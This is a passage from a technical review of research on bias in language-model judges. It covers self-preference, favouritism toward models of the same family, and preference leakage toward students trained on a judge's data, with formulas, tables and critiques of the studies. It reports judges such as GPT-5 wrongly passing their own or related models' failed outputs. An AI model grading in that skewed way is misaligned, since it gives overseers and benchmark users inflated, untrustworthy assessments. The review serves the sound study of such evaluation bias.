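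Unreliable votes can also widen the gap. Suppose GPT-4's answer was better in 97% of the pairs and one vote in ten was a mistake. Users would then have voted against GPT-4 in about 12% of the pairs, as they did, but GPT-4's answer would have been better in nearly four-fifths of those. A flawless judge would disagree with every one of these mistaken votes and look badly biased.

One disputed pair began with the request "Please list the blue items". GPT-3.5 gave only a list. GPT-4 first said that, as a language model, it could not see the objects around the user, then gave a similar list. The user and GPT-3.5 both preferred GPT-3.5's answer, while GPT-4 preferred its own. Neither answer contains an error, and GPT-4's opening is similar to the disclaimers that the Zephyr developers filtered out of UltraChat.

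To explain such verdicts, Wataoka and colleagues looked at perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a particular model. For an answer y of N tokens to a prompt x, it is

$$\text{PPL}(y) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})\Big)$$

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token in view of everything before it. If every token has a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2, and if every token has a probability of 1/10, it is 10. A model's own answers tend to have low perplexity for that model, since it builds them from tokens that it finds probable.

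Wataoka and colleagues sorted the Chatbot Arena pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers, then compared how often the judge and the users preferred the first one. Four of the six open models they tested favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For most of the six, it made little difference whether the judge had written one of the answers. The researchers concluded that these judges favour familiar text, and favour their own because it is the most familiar to them.

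GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were not among the six because OpenAI did not provide the necessary probabilities. Newer Llama models showed the same pattern, so the explanation is plausible for GPT-4 too, but nobody has confirmed it. If the explanation is right, the bias could extend beyond the judge's own text and benefit a student trained to write like the judge.

### Tasks with an answer key

Questions with definite answers avoid the problem of unreliable votes. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used competition maths problems, multiple-choice questions from MMLU and short programming tasks. Their judges were 11 open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 series. Each compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. To measure the judges' accuracy, the researchers used only pairs in which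 exactly one answer was correct.

Models that solved more problems were also better judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three tasks. They voted for their own answers more often, and those answers were usually correct. When Qwen2.5-72B, the largest Qwen model in the study, voted for its own answer to a maths problem, that answer was correct about 97% of the time.

It did much worse on problems that it had got wrong and its opponent had got right, voting for its own answer in 86% of these cases in maths and 73% on MMLU. Stronger judges gave fewer wrong answers, but they voted for them more often than weaker judges did. Judges voted for their own wrong answers less often when they wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and less often still if they had been trained to reason at length.

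An answer key shows which answer is right, but not why the judge preferred the wrong one. A model that makes an algebra mistake while solving a problem may well repeat it when grading the solution. It would then approve the wrong answer no matter who wrote it.

### A panel as the standard for open-ended answers

Most chat requests have no answer key, so a different group, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), used a panel of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 in *Beyond the Surface*. They called the panel's majority verdicts "gold judgments" and measured a judge's bias as the win rate it gave its own answers minus the win rate the panel gave them. This is the bias in the formula, with the panel deciding which answer is better.

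The test prompts came from AlpacaEval, a translation benchmark and TruthfulQA. On 100 AlpacaEval prompts, human annotators gave Llama-3.1-70B a win rate of 63% against a smaller Llama model, and the panel gave it 66%. The panel and the annotators agreed on 74 individual verdicts. The panel therefore seems reasonably close to human judgement on average, but it is made up of language models and may share their preferences.

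Comparison with the panel sometimes shows that a judge does not favour its own answers. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama-3.1-70B, while the panel gave them 54.5%, so Qwen slightly underrated its own answers relative to the panel. The Llama model gave Qwen's answers only 50.0%, so the two judges' figures alone would suggest mild self-preference in both.

Chen and colleagues found less bias in larger judges. When they paired Qwen models of various sizes with Llama-3.1-70B, the bias was 41.7 points for the model with half a billion parameters and 2.1 points for the one with 14 billion. This can be consistent with the maths results, where strong judges favoured their own wrong answers more, because the maths figure covers only ILSP, while the panel study measured the whole bias. A stronger model has fewer worse answers to favour, so the total bias can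 shrink even if ILSP grows.

The smallest model's measured bias of 41.7 points probably isn't favouritism. If its answers deserved to win about 8% of the time against a far larger model, choosing at random would make them win 50% of the time, a bias of 42 points.

To test whether style matters, the same researchers had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in a single style, either attractive or humorous, and left DeepSeek-V3 out of the panel for this experiment. With the attractive style, the bias of the base model Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2, and that of the 70B version fell from 3.3 to 1.4. With the humorous style, Qwen2.5-7B's bias fell from 8.4 to 5.9. Style therefore seems to account for part of the bias, and for more than half of it in some judges. The rest might come from the content of the answers, or from traces of style that the rewriting left behind.

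They also trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on UltraChat-200k, the filtered dataset that Zephyr used. The Llama model's bias fell from 10.5 points to 2.1, and the Qwen model's from 2.1 to 1.1. Meta's and Alibaba's own chat versions, trained on different data, had biases of 6.1 and 7.6 points when paired with each other.

The shared data may have given both models similar preferences, or it may have made their answers so similar that there was little basis for preferring one. Either way, self-preference seems to depend partly on the data used to train the judge to write answers.

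### What judges do with other models' wrong answers

Both groups had an outside standard of quality, but neither checked how a judge treats a comparable bad answer from another model. Roytburg and colleagues argue that, without this check, researchers can mistake poor judgement for favouritism. A judge tends to write bad answers to questions that are hard for it, and its verdicts on those questions are also the least reliable. It may choose its own bad answer because it is guessing or misses the error, not because it wrote the answer.

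Their control works as follows:

1. They find the prompts on which the judge's answer is worse than an opponent's.
2. For each prompt, they look for other models whose answers are also worse than that opponent's.
3. The judge compares each of these substitutes with the opponent's answer, in both orders.
4. They subtract the judge's average vote for the substitutes from its vote for its own answer.

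Self-preference is the difference between how often a judge votes for its own worse answers and how often it votes for equally wrong answers from other models. In the earlier example, the judge voted for its own worse answers with a probability of 0.40. If the probability is 0.35 for other models' equally wrong answers, only 0.05 is self-preference. That accounts for two of the judge's 16 undeserved votes, and the other 14 would have gone to any comparable wrong answer.

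Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies with this control, including the summarisation study and both of those led by researchers named Chen. They covered 16 models and nine datasets. These are some of the results:

| Judge and task | Vote for its own worse answers | What remains after the control |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AlpacaEval | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AlpacaEval | 39.1% | 6.8 points |
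| Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 22.9 points |
| Gemma-2-27B, maths | 42.7% | 1.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 18.7% | −12.6 points |

The smallest Qwen model judged roughly at chance, giving about half its vote to a worse answer whether or not it had written that answer.

The paper's abstract and introduction describe its main figure, 89.6%, in opposite ways. According to the abstract, the results that remain statistically significant cover 89.6% of the total self-preference. According to the introduction, judges' uncertainty accounts for 89.6% of it. The full results support the introduction. Across the 50 listed combinations of judge and task outside summarisation, the control removes an average of 89.6% of the self-preference, leaving about a tenth.

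This figure is an average of percentage reductions, some of which exceed 100% because the judge turned out to favour other models' wrong answers over its own. The underlying votes show a similar reduction. Across the 50 combinations, judges gave their own worse answers an average of about 39% of the vote, and about 5 points of that remained after the control.

This is a serious objection to the earlier measurements, but some self-preference remains. With the summarisation tasks included, 28 of 54 combinations still showed a statistically significant preference. It stood out in the larger Qwen models and Llama-3.3-70B, so strong judges' tendency to favour their own errors is partly real. The control also removed less on open-ended prompts than in maths, an average of 79% on AlpacaEval compared with 99%. Some individual results are based on very few cases, such as the 20 maths problems for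 Qwen2.5-72B.

With the control in place, the benefit of written reasoning looks less certain. Reasoning reduced Llama-3.3-70B's remaining self-preference on MMLU from 23.3 points to 9.7, but raised Qwen2.5-14B's in maths from −2.8 points to 18.4.

A possible weakness is that two answers can both lose to a third without being equally bad. Roytburg and colleagues tried stricter matching, for example by using only substitutes with the same wrong final answer as the judge's, and got broadly similar results. Such matching works for maths and multiple choice, but it is much harder to tell whether two chat answers or summaries are equally wrong.

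The control also removes any preference for features that the judge's own answers share with the substitutes. If a judge favours numbered lists, and the substitutes contain them as often as its own answers do, the subtraction will cancel that preference. This is the right result for testing whether authorship matters. But the shared preference still matters a great deal for circularity, because it can inflate the score of a student that has learned to satisfy it.

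### Evidence from newer judges

Studies from 2026 disagree about whether current models still favour their own answers when judging. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used pairs of answers that two other models had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. In one pair, both answers recommended cleaning a showerhead with a bag of vinegar. The researchers measured how often a judge chose its own answer from these pairs, then subtracted a baseline from pairs that did not include the judge's answer. Across 20 models, the more capable ones did not reliably show less self-preference, and often showed more.

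In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested for self-preference without having the models write anything. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then rated their own and one another's choices from 1 to 7 without knowing whose they were. Seven of the ten gave their own choices higher average ratings, but nearly every other judge also rated highly the choices of Kimi K2.6, the model with the largest gap. The average self-preference was practically zero after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that each used the same two neighbouring scores for at least 81% of their ratings.

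The judges' preference for their own choices returned when the prompt labelled who had made them. The judges rated a set of choices about 0.4 points higher when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another language model's, whether or not the label was true.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found a clear effect in medicine, without labels. Two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen series answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each of the eight then ranked all the answers. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did. All eight judges favoured their own answers, including those whose answers ranked among the weakest. In conversations with simulated patients, the gap was about half as large.

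These findings may be compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Ansari and colleagues had different judges assess the same answer, while Roytburg and colleagues had the same judge assess different answers. A model that rates a certain drug as the best first treatment will recommend it when answering and reward answers that recommend it when judging. The medical study counts this as self-preference, but the control with substitutes removes it whenever the substitutes recommend the same drug. Blind self-preference may have disappeared in the story experiment because none of the wording was familiar to the judge.

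Many judges probably rate their own written answers higher than other judges rate them. It is still unclear how much of this comes from authorship itself and how much from shared beliefs and familiar style.

### What is known about GPT-4

Most of the better-controlled evidence does not cover GPT-4 as a judge. The study with answer keys used OpenAI's models only as opponents, and the study with the panel used GPT-4o-mini to help set the standard. Panickssery and colleagues could train only GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own text.

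The studies that tested GPT-4 all found that it chose its own answers more often than people chose them. They covered MT-Bench answers, Chatbot Arena conversations and news summaries, and the gap ranged from 2.3 points in the Chatbot Arena data to a much larger one on the summaries.

Only the summaries have been tested with the control for uncertainty, and there the result reversed. When GPT-4's summary was worse than the opponent's, GPT-4 gave it a little under half of the vote, but it gave other models' worse summaries about 67% on CNN/DailyMail and 70% on XSUM. This evidence suggests that GPT-4 judged its own weaker summaries more harshly than those of other models.

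I would not lean on that reversal too heavily.

The substitute summaries came from Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B. These models are all newer than GPT-4, so their summaries may have been better than GPT-4's even where both lost to the opponent's. The figures also come from only 59 and 104 cases, and GPT-5, another OpenAI model, decided which summaries were worse.

GPT-4's tendency to vote for its own answers is well documented, but no study has shown that authorship causes it when the judge can't see who wrote the answers.

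In Zephyr's recipe, GPT-4 graded its own text only in UltraFeedback. There, it gave its own answers and GPT-3.5-turbo's almost the same average rating. This gives little sign of strong self-preference, though GPT-4 may have overrated both.

On the benchmarks, GPT-4 graded Zephyr's answers rather than its own. In the later version of AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo is both judge and opponent, so a preference for its own answers would lower the student model's win rate. Self-preference could raise a student model's score only if it extended to text that other models wrote.

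## Whether judges favour models of their own family

GPT-3.5-turbo wrote Zephyr's SFT answers and GPT-4 graded the finished model, so the relevant bias is family preference. A judge with this bias favours answers from other models in its family more than their quality warrants.

### What counts as a family

Most studies define a model family by product name, so GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are one family and the Llama models another. The name is a proxy for a shared developer, pretraining data or architecture, or for distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Any of these can make two models alike, but they don't always occur together. Zephyr, for example, was built from the weights of a Mistral model but learned to chat mostly from text generated by OpenAI's models. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) note in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*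 that most models are probably related to some degree, and that how to define and measure this is an open question.

Judges can also favour models from other companies. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), Koyama, Wada and colleagues had 12 models caption 4,500 images and score one another's captions, then adjusted for each judge's strictness and each writer's average score. Four of the models were built on Alibaba's Qwen, though not all by Alibaba, and they favoured one another in 9 of 12 pairings. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two successors that had inherited parts of its training pipeline. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also favoured each other, although they come from different companies. The researchers could not explain why, because the training data is secret.

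DiffusionGemma is harder to classify because its developers fine-tuned it from Gemma 4, but it is a diffusion model, which fills in a whole block of text at once instead of writing one token after another. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026) grouped six judges by how they generate text, which put DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 in opposite groups. On a ten-point scale, DiffusionGemma rated other diffusion models' answers 0.46 points lower than conventional models' answers that the remaining judges rated equally. This gap could reflect a bias against other diffusion models, but a preference for Gemma 4, DiffusionGemma's closest relative, would also widen it.

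### Holding the answer fixed and changing the judge

A judge may often pick answers from its own family because those answers are better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly this can distort a measurement of favouritism, and how to avoid it. Four families of open models, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, each answered 194 prompts from the chat benchmarks MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and WildBench. One judge from each family then compared every pair of answers in both orders, giving 9,312 judgments (194 prompts × 6 pairs of families × 2 orders × 4 judges). The paper reports that no judge saw its own answers.

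A family's support from a judge is its average share of that judge's vote, counting half a vote when the judge's choice changes with the order of the answers. One test for favouritism compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. Another compares the support one family's answers get from that family's own judge with the support the same answers get from the other three judges.

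| Family | Support from own judge | Own judge's support for other families | Difference | Other judges' support for this family | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.160 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.057 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.056 | 0.509 | 0.034 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | −0.004 | 0.421 | 0.076 |

With the answers held fixed, the Qwen and Yi judges favoured their own families equally, with a figure of 0.076 each. The first test made Qwen look heavily biased (0.160) and Yi look neutral (−0.004), but the other judges also gave Qwen's answers the most support and Yi's the least.

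The algebra is short. Write the support that judge j gives family c as

$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

where b_c is the general strength of family c's answers and γ_jc is whatever extra support judge j in particular gives them. The strengths sum to zero across families, and the extras sum to zero for each judge and for each family. For a family f, the two differences then come to

$$\text{same judge, other families: } \tfrac{4}{3}\,(b_f + \gamma_{ff}) \qquad\quad \text{same answers, other judges: } \tfrac{4}{3}\,\gamma_{ff}$$

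Only the first measure includes the quality of the answers, b_f. In the data, its correlation with the families' estimated strength was 0.95, compared with −0.24 for the second measure.

By the corrected figures, a family's answers got an average of 6.7 percentage points more support from a related judge than from unrelated ones. For comparison, the median gap in win rate between neighbouring models in the top ten of an AlpacaEval leaderboard was 1.09 points, though win rate is a different quantity.

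The corrected measure can show a lift even for a neutral judge, because every vote for one family is a vote against another. Suppose the Llama judge were neutral and the other three each gave their own family 6.4 extra points, taken equally from the other families. Those three would show lifts of about 7.8 points, close to what Awuni and colleagues found. Llama would show a lift of 2.1 points because the other judges had marked it down. Llama's measured lift of 3.4 points is therefore weak evidence that Llama judges favour Llama models.

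### Human labels and familiar text

Quality could still partly explain the preference if, for example, Qwen's judge were better than the others at recognising what is good about Qwen's answers. To check this, Awuni and colleagues had people label 400 of the pairs without knowing which models had written them. They dropped one of the three annotators for poor quality before the analysis. The other two agreed on 266 pairs, of which 248 could be matched to verdicts from all four judges. On these 248 pairs, a related judge raised an answer's odds of winning by about 45%. The figure was about 47% after the human verdict was added to the statistical model, so differences in quality that people could see did not explain the preference.

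The researchers also measured how predictable each answer was to each judge, using the first 400 characters. Text by a model from the judge's own family had a perplexity of about 2, and text by an unrelated model about 4. When they controlled for predictability, the coefficient for family membership shrank by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, and the advantage in odds fell from 35% to 12%.

The result does not show that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. Adding another variable to this kind of model can by itself change a coefficient, and some third property might make an answer both predictable and attractive to a judge. The result does fit the perplexity explanation of self-preference, but Pombal and colleagues found that judges still favoured their own programs when the comparison included only the outputs most predictable to the judge.

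The human check is also limited, since the two annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs. Swapping the order of the answers changed the judges' choice of winner in 55% of cases, and in 79% for Gemma. Counting these cases as ties removes the effect of order, but it also hides any family preference in them. A repeat with smaller judges gave a lift of 6.6 points, but each family had only two models in the study, so these judges were probably rating their own answers.

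The study covers no closed models, and so none of the GPT models that judged Zephyr and its contemporaries.

### GPT and Claude judges

The medical study by Ansari and colleagues did include closed models. On average, judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. The researchers caution that this average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so they could not separate family preference from self-preference.

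Judges seem to have favoured both their own answers and their siblings' answers. Half of the same-family rankings are of a judge's own answer and half are of its sibling's. If judges had favoured only their own answers, by the 1.22 positions that the study reports for self-preference, the same-family figure would have been about 0.6. It was 1.27, so judges must also have favoured their siblings' answers by more than a full position.

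Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings as the standard of quality instead of other judges. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts, and trained annotators rated all 5,364 answers on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. The same nine models then rated the answers. The researchers fitted this equation to a judge's rating S̃ of an answer:

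$$\tilde{S} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,[\text{own answer}] + \lambda_F\,[\text{relative's answer}] + \eta_d + \epsilon$$

S is the human rating, δ_j is the judge's general leniency, and β_j is how closely its ratings follow the human ones. Each bracket equals 1 when the description inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so γ_j is the judge's bonus for its own answers and λ_F is its bonus for answers from other models in its family. The remaining terms are a constant, an adjustment for the quality being rated, and random error.

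GPT and Claude judges favoured other models from their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, overrated both Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Controlling for length barely changed the results, nor did replacing the human ratings with those of judges from a family left out of the analysis. The biases were small, but so were the gaps between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o differed by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the amount by which judges overrated their own answers.

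### Criteria that a program can check

If a program decides whether an answer is right, disagreement over what makes a good answer can be ruled out. Pombal and colleagues studied judges that mark answers against a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria. They used two benchmarks with criteria that a program can check. IFEval has instructions such as not to use commas, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems with unit tests. For a third benchmark, HealthBench, which has medical conversations and often subjective criteria, they used a majority vote of five models as the reference.

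The researchers took the criteria that each answer failed and measured how often each judge wrongly marked them as met. They then divided the judge's rate for its own answers, and its rate for its relatives' answers, by its rate for unrelated models' answers. A ratio of 1 means no favouritism. GPT-5, for example, wrongly marked as passed 38% of the unit tests that its own programs failed and 1.9% of those that unrelated models' programs failed, a ratio of about 20. Each cell in the table gives the ratio for a judge's own answers, then the ratio for its relatives' answers.

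| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 / 1.16 | 20.15 / 11.91 | 1.54 / 1.37 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 / 1.50 | 5.97 / 8.95 | 1.00 / 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 / 1.10 | 1.78 / 1.62 | 0.93 / 0.89 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 / 1.18 | 0.83 / 1.18 | 1.12 / 1.06 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 / 1.03 | 1.03 / 1.04 | 1.10 / 1.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 / 1.11 | 1.34 / 1.20 | 0.71 / 0.72 |

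All 12 judges had family ratios above 1 on IFEval, though most of the ratios were too close to 1 to be statistically clear. On LiveCodeBench, 11 of the 12 were clearly above 1. So judges can overrate models of their own family even when the criteria are objective.

The two very large family ratios should be read with some caution. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrongly passed GPT-5's failures even more often than its own. Favouritism doesn't explain that well, but difficulty might, because GPT-5 rarely fails and the mistakes it does make are hard to spot. Pombal and colleagues controlled for difficulty only when judges assessed their own programs, not their relatives'. With that control, GPT-5's ratio for its own programs stayed above 7 except among those easiest to judge. GPT-5's family ratio of 11.91 also conflicts with a head-to-head comparison in the same paper, in which GPT-5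 wrongly passed its own failures 5.5 times as often as GPT-oss-120B's. That comparison would put the family ratio nearer 4.

On HealthBench, the overall scores show a different pattern from the ratios. Compared with how it rated models in general, GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points out of 100 but underrated GPT-oss-120B by 1.5. The ratios count only criteria that a judge wrongly marked as met, while the scores also reflect criteria it wrongly marked as unmet.

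The scores also show why it matters to compare judges on the same answers. Gemma 3 27B overrated its small relative Gemma 3 4B by 4.4 points, which the researchers took as part of a family effect, but Qwen 3 30B, from a different family, overrated the same model by 4.9 points.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

A judge may pass a relative's wrong answer because it would have given the same answer itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this idea by measuring similarity directly, without relying on family names. Their measure starts from how often two models agree and corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

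$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

In the simplest version, c_obs is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time would match on 82% of questions by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they match on 91%, κ is 0.5. The full version also accounts for the models' confidence and whether they choose the same wrong answer.

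Nine judges marked 39 models' written answers to exam questions as correct or incorrect, without seeing the solutions. Similarity and true accuracy were calculated from a multiple-choice version of the same questions. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate (51% against 41%).

Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges they tested gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. After they controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65. Shared errors could inflate scores in this way even if judges had no preference for the style of related models. The study also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so a judge from another company may share more blind spots with the model it scores than expected.

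### Where the studies disagree

The studies conflict most over Qwen and Llama. Awuni and colleagues found a lift of 7.6 points for Qwen. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also held the answers fixed, but its large Qwen judge gave smaller Qwen models a win rate 2.8 points lower than other judges did. Its Gemma and Llama judges favoured their relatives by 3.8 and 2.6 points. Both studies controlled for general answer quality in the same way, so the difference probably comes from the task or the particular models. Llama judges showed no family preference when compared with human ratings, some preference on programming tests, and a preference against their own family on medical conversations.

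The format of the judgment may explain part of this. A judge that has to pick a winner can turn a slight preference into a full vote, while one that gives ratings may give both answers the same score. In the study by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, most average ratings were between 0.90 and 1, which left little room to score a favoured answer higher. Pombal and colleagues compared formats directly and found much more self-preference in pairwise comparisons than in ratings or rubrics. They reported this contrast only for self-preference, not for favouring other models in the same family.

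Whether a judge appears to favour its own family also depends on whose ratings it is compared with. Suppose all language models rate a certain style higher than people do, and GPT models use that style most. A GPT judge would then seem to favour its family when compared with human raters, but not when compared with other model judges, because they would overrate the same answers. For a benchmark score, the comparison with human ratings is more relevant, since developers present the score as a sign of what people will find useful.

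### GPT-4 as a judge of GPT-3.5

Spiliopoulou and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 favours GPT-3.5 Turbo, the pairing that matters for Zephyr. They reanalysed the HELM Instruct data, in which crowdworkers, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 had rated answers from four models. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only one of the four from GPT-4's family. GPT-4 rated GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers higher than the crowdworkers' ratings would predict, which the researchers counted as family bias.

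Because this result covers only one related model, it can't show whether the family connection caused the bonus. The equation has no term for how much language models in general overrate GPT-3.5 Turbo. If Claude v1.3 also overrated it, the bonus might reflect a preference shared by both companies' models, or good qualities that the crowdworkers missed.

GPT-4 therefore probably favoured GPT-3.5's answers somewhat more than people did, whatever the reason, so it is plausible that GPT-4 would also score a student model higher for imitating them.

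## Whether judges favour students trained on their data

Preference leakage, the bias closest to Zephyr's case, occurs when a judge favours a student because it was trained on data from that judge or a related model. It differs from self-preference, where the judge grades its own answer, in that the student wrote the answer but may have picked up the judge's habits during training.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, introduced the term and ran the main experiment on the subject, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They define leakage by the relation between the model that generates the training data and the judge. The two are related if:

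- they are the same model
- one of them learned from data that the other generated
- they belong to the same model family.

This definition describes how developers set up an evaluation, whereas self-preference is a property of the judge. Nahhas, Cai and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking*, calling self-preference a bias of the evaluator and leakage a confound of the framework. A judge could therefore be fair when comparing two students trained on data from people, but unfair when one of them was trained on data from the judge.

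### One base model, three writers

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They used SFT to train three copies of Mistral-7B, which is also Zephyr's base model, each on one model's answers. They did the same with Qwen-2.5-14B. They started from the base models because the official chat versions might already have learned from another company's model.

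The students answered the prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0 and the 500 questions of Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Each base model gave three pairs of students, and all three writers judged every pair. In each pair, two of the judges had written the training data for one student each, and the third had written data for neither.

This design is good because the students in a pair share a base model and prompts, so they differ only in whose answers they learned from. The judges also read the same answers, as in the study by Awuni and colleagues.

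### The preference leakage score

Li and colleagues measure leakage with a score that compares two judges' verdicts on their own two students. They work through one case, the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini on AlpacaEval 2.0:

1. GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 55.1%, and Gemini gives the same student 36.8%. The average is 45.95%, and GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above it.
2. Gemini gives its own student 63.2%, and GPT-4o gives that student 44.9%. The average is 54.05%, and Gemini's figure is 16.9% above it.
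3. The score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, or 18.4%.

AlpacaEval 2.0 has no ties, so these four win rates contain only two independent numbers. Let a be GPT-4o's win rate for its own student and b be Gemini's win rate for that same student. The win rates for Gemini's student are then 1 − a and 1 − b, and the preference leakage score (PLS) becomes

$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a-b}{a+b} + \frac{a-b}{2-a-b}\right) = \frac{a-b}{(a+b)(2-a-b)}$$

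If a and b average 50%, the denominator is 1 and the score is a − b, the gap between the two judges. The denominator shrinks when the students are unequal. If a and b average 80%, the score is about 1.6 times the gap, so the same gap looks like more bias than it would with evenly matched students.

The formula printed in the paper averages one judge's win rates for both students, instead of two judges' win rates for one student as in this worked case. Read literally, it always equals a − b, which is 18.3% here.

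A gap between two judges doesn't show which of them is biased. Suppose a is 60% and b is 40%. If the students are equally good, each judge overrates its own by ten points. If GPT-4o's student deserves 40%, Gemini is right and GPT-4o's bias accounts for the whole gap. If it deserves 60%, GPT-4o is right and Gemini's bias accounts for the whole gap. The score is 20% in all three cases. A preference that both judges share doesn't affect the gap, because it moves a and b together.

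### Scores for the six pairs

The table gives the published scores. Arena-Hard allows ties, but Li and colleagues counted only outright wins. The last column therefore gives Arena-Hard scores recalculated from their win, tie and loss figures, with a tie counted as half a win.

| Students | Writers, who also judge | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard, published | Arena-Hard, ties as half a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
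| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 18.4% | 28.7% | 17.7% |
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and Llama | 1.4% | −6.7% | 1.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Llama and Gemini | 19.8% | 13.1% | 5.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 18.6% | 37.1% | 25.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Llama | 2.3% | 1.0% | 8.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | Llama and Gemini | 18.4% | 25.4% | 18.1% |

Leaving out ties makes most of the Arena-Hard scores larger, because a similar gap is divided by smaller win rates. The highest score, 37.1%, falls to 25.6% when ties count as half a win. The score for the Qwen students of GPT-4o and Llama rises instead, from about zero to 8.5%, because the Llama judge called a tie in more than half of those comparisons. The −6.7% figure looks like an error, since the win rates behind it give −1.5%, which is also the figure in an appendix to the paper.

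The main pattern remains after these corrections. Scores are clearly positive when Gemini is one of the two judges and small when the judges are GPT-4o and Llama.

The result for GPT-4o and Gemini is also quite robust. Three repetitions of the experiment gave similar scores. Rewording the judge's prompt changed the Mistral students' AlpacaEval score from 18.4% to 16.5% and their Arena-Hard score from 28.7% to 38.7%. A Chinese version with a newer Qwen student gave an average score of 32.1%, compared with 25.7% in English. These checks make it unlikely that the gap between the judges is a fluke, but they don't show what causes it.

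### Which judge favours its student

For every pair, the third judge can serve as a neutral reference. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the Llama judge gave GPT-4o's Mistral student a 49.5% win rate against Gemini's. The GPT-4o judge gave the same student 55.1%, which is 5.6 points higher, and the Gemini judge gave it 36.8%, which is 12.7 points lower. By this standard, the Gemini judge accounts for more than two-thirds of the gap between the GPT-4o and Gemini judges in the worked case.

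Li and colleagues also had three annotators compare the Mistral students' answers to 100 of the AlpacaEval prompts, and took the majority vote. The table shows how many points higher each judge rated its own student than the uninvolved judge did, and how many points higher than the annotators did.

| Judge | Writer behind the opposing student | Mistral students, above uninvolved judge | Qwen students, above uninvolved judge | Mistral students, above people |
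|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Gemini | +5.6 | +5.4 | +5.4 |
| GPT-4o | Llama | −4.2 | −1.8 | +5.8 |
| Gemini | GPT-4o | +12.7 | +13.1 | +12.8 |
| Gemini | Llama | +20.5 | +23.9 | +18.9 |
| Llama | GPT-4o | +5.5 | +4.0 | −10.1 |
| Llama | Gemini | −3.6 | −7.2 | +3.0 |

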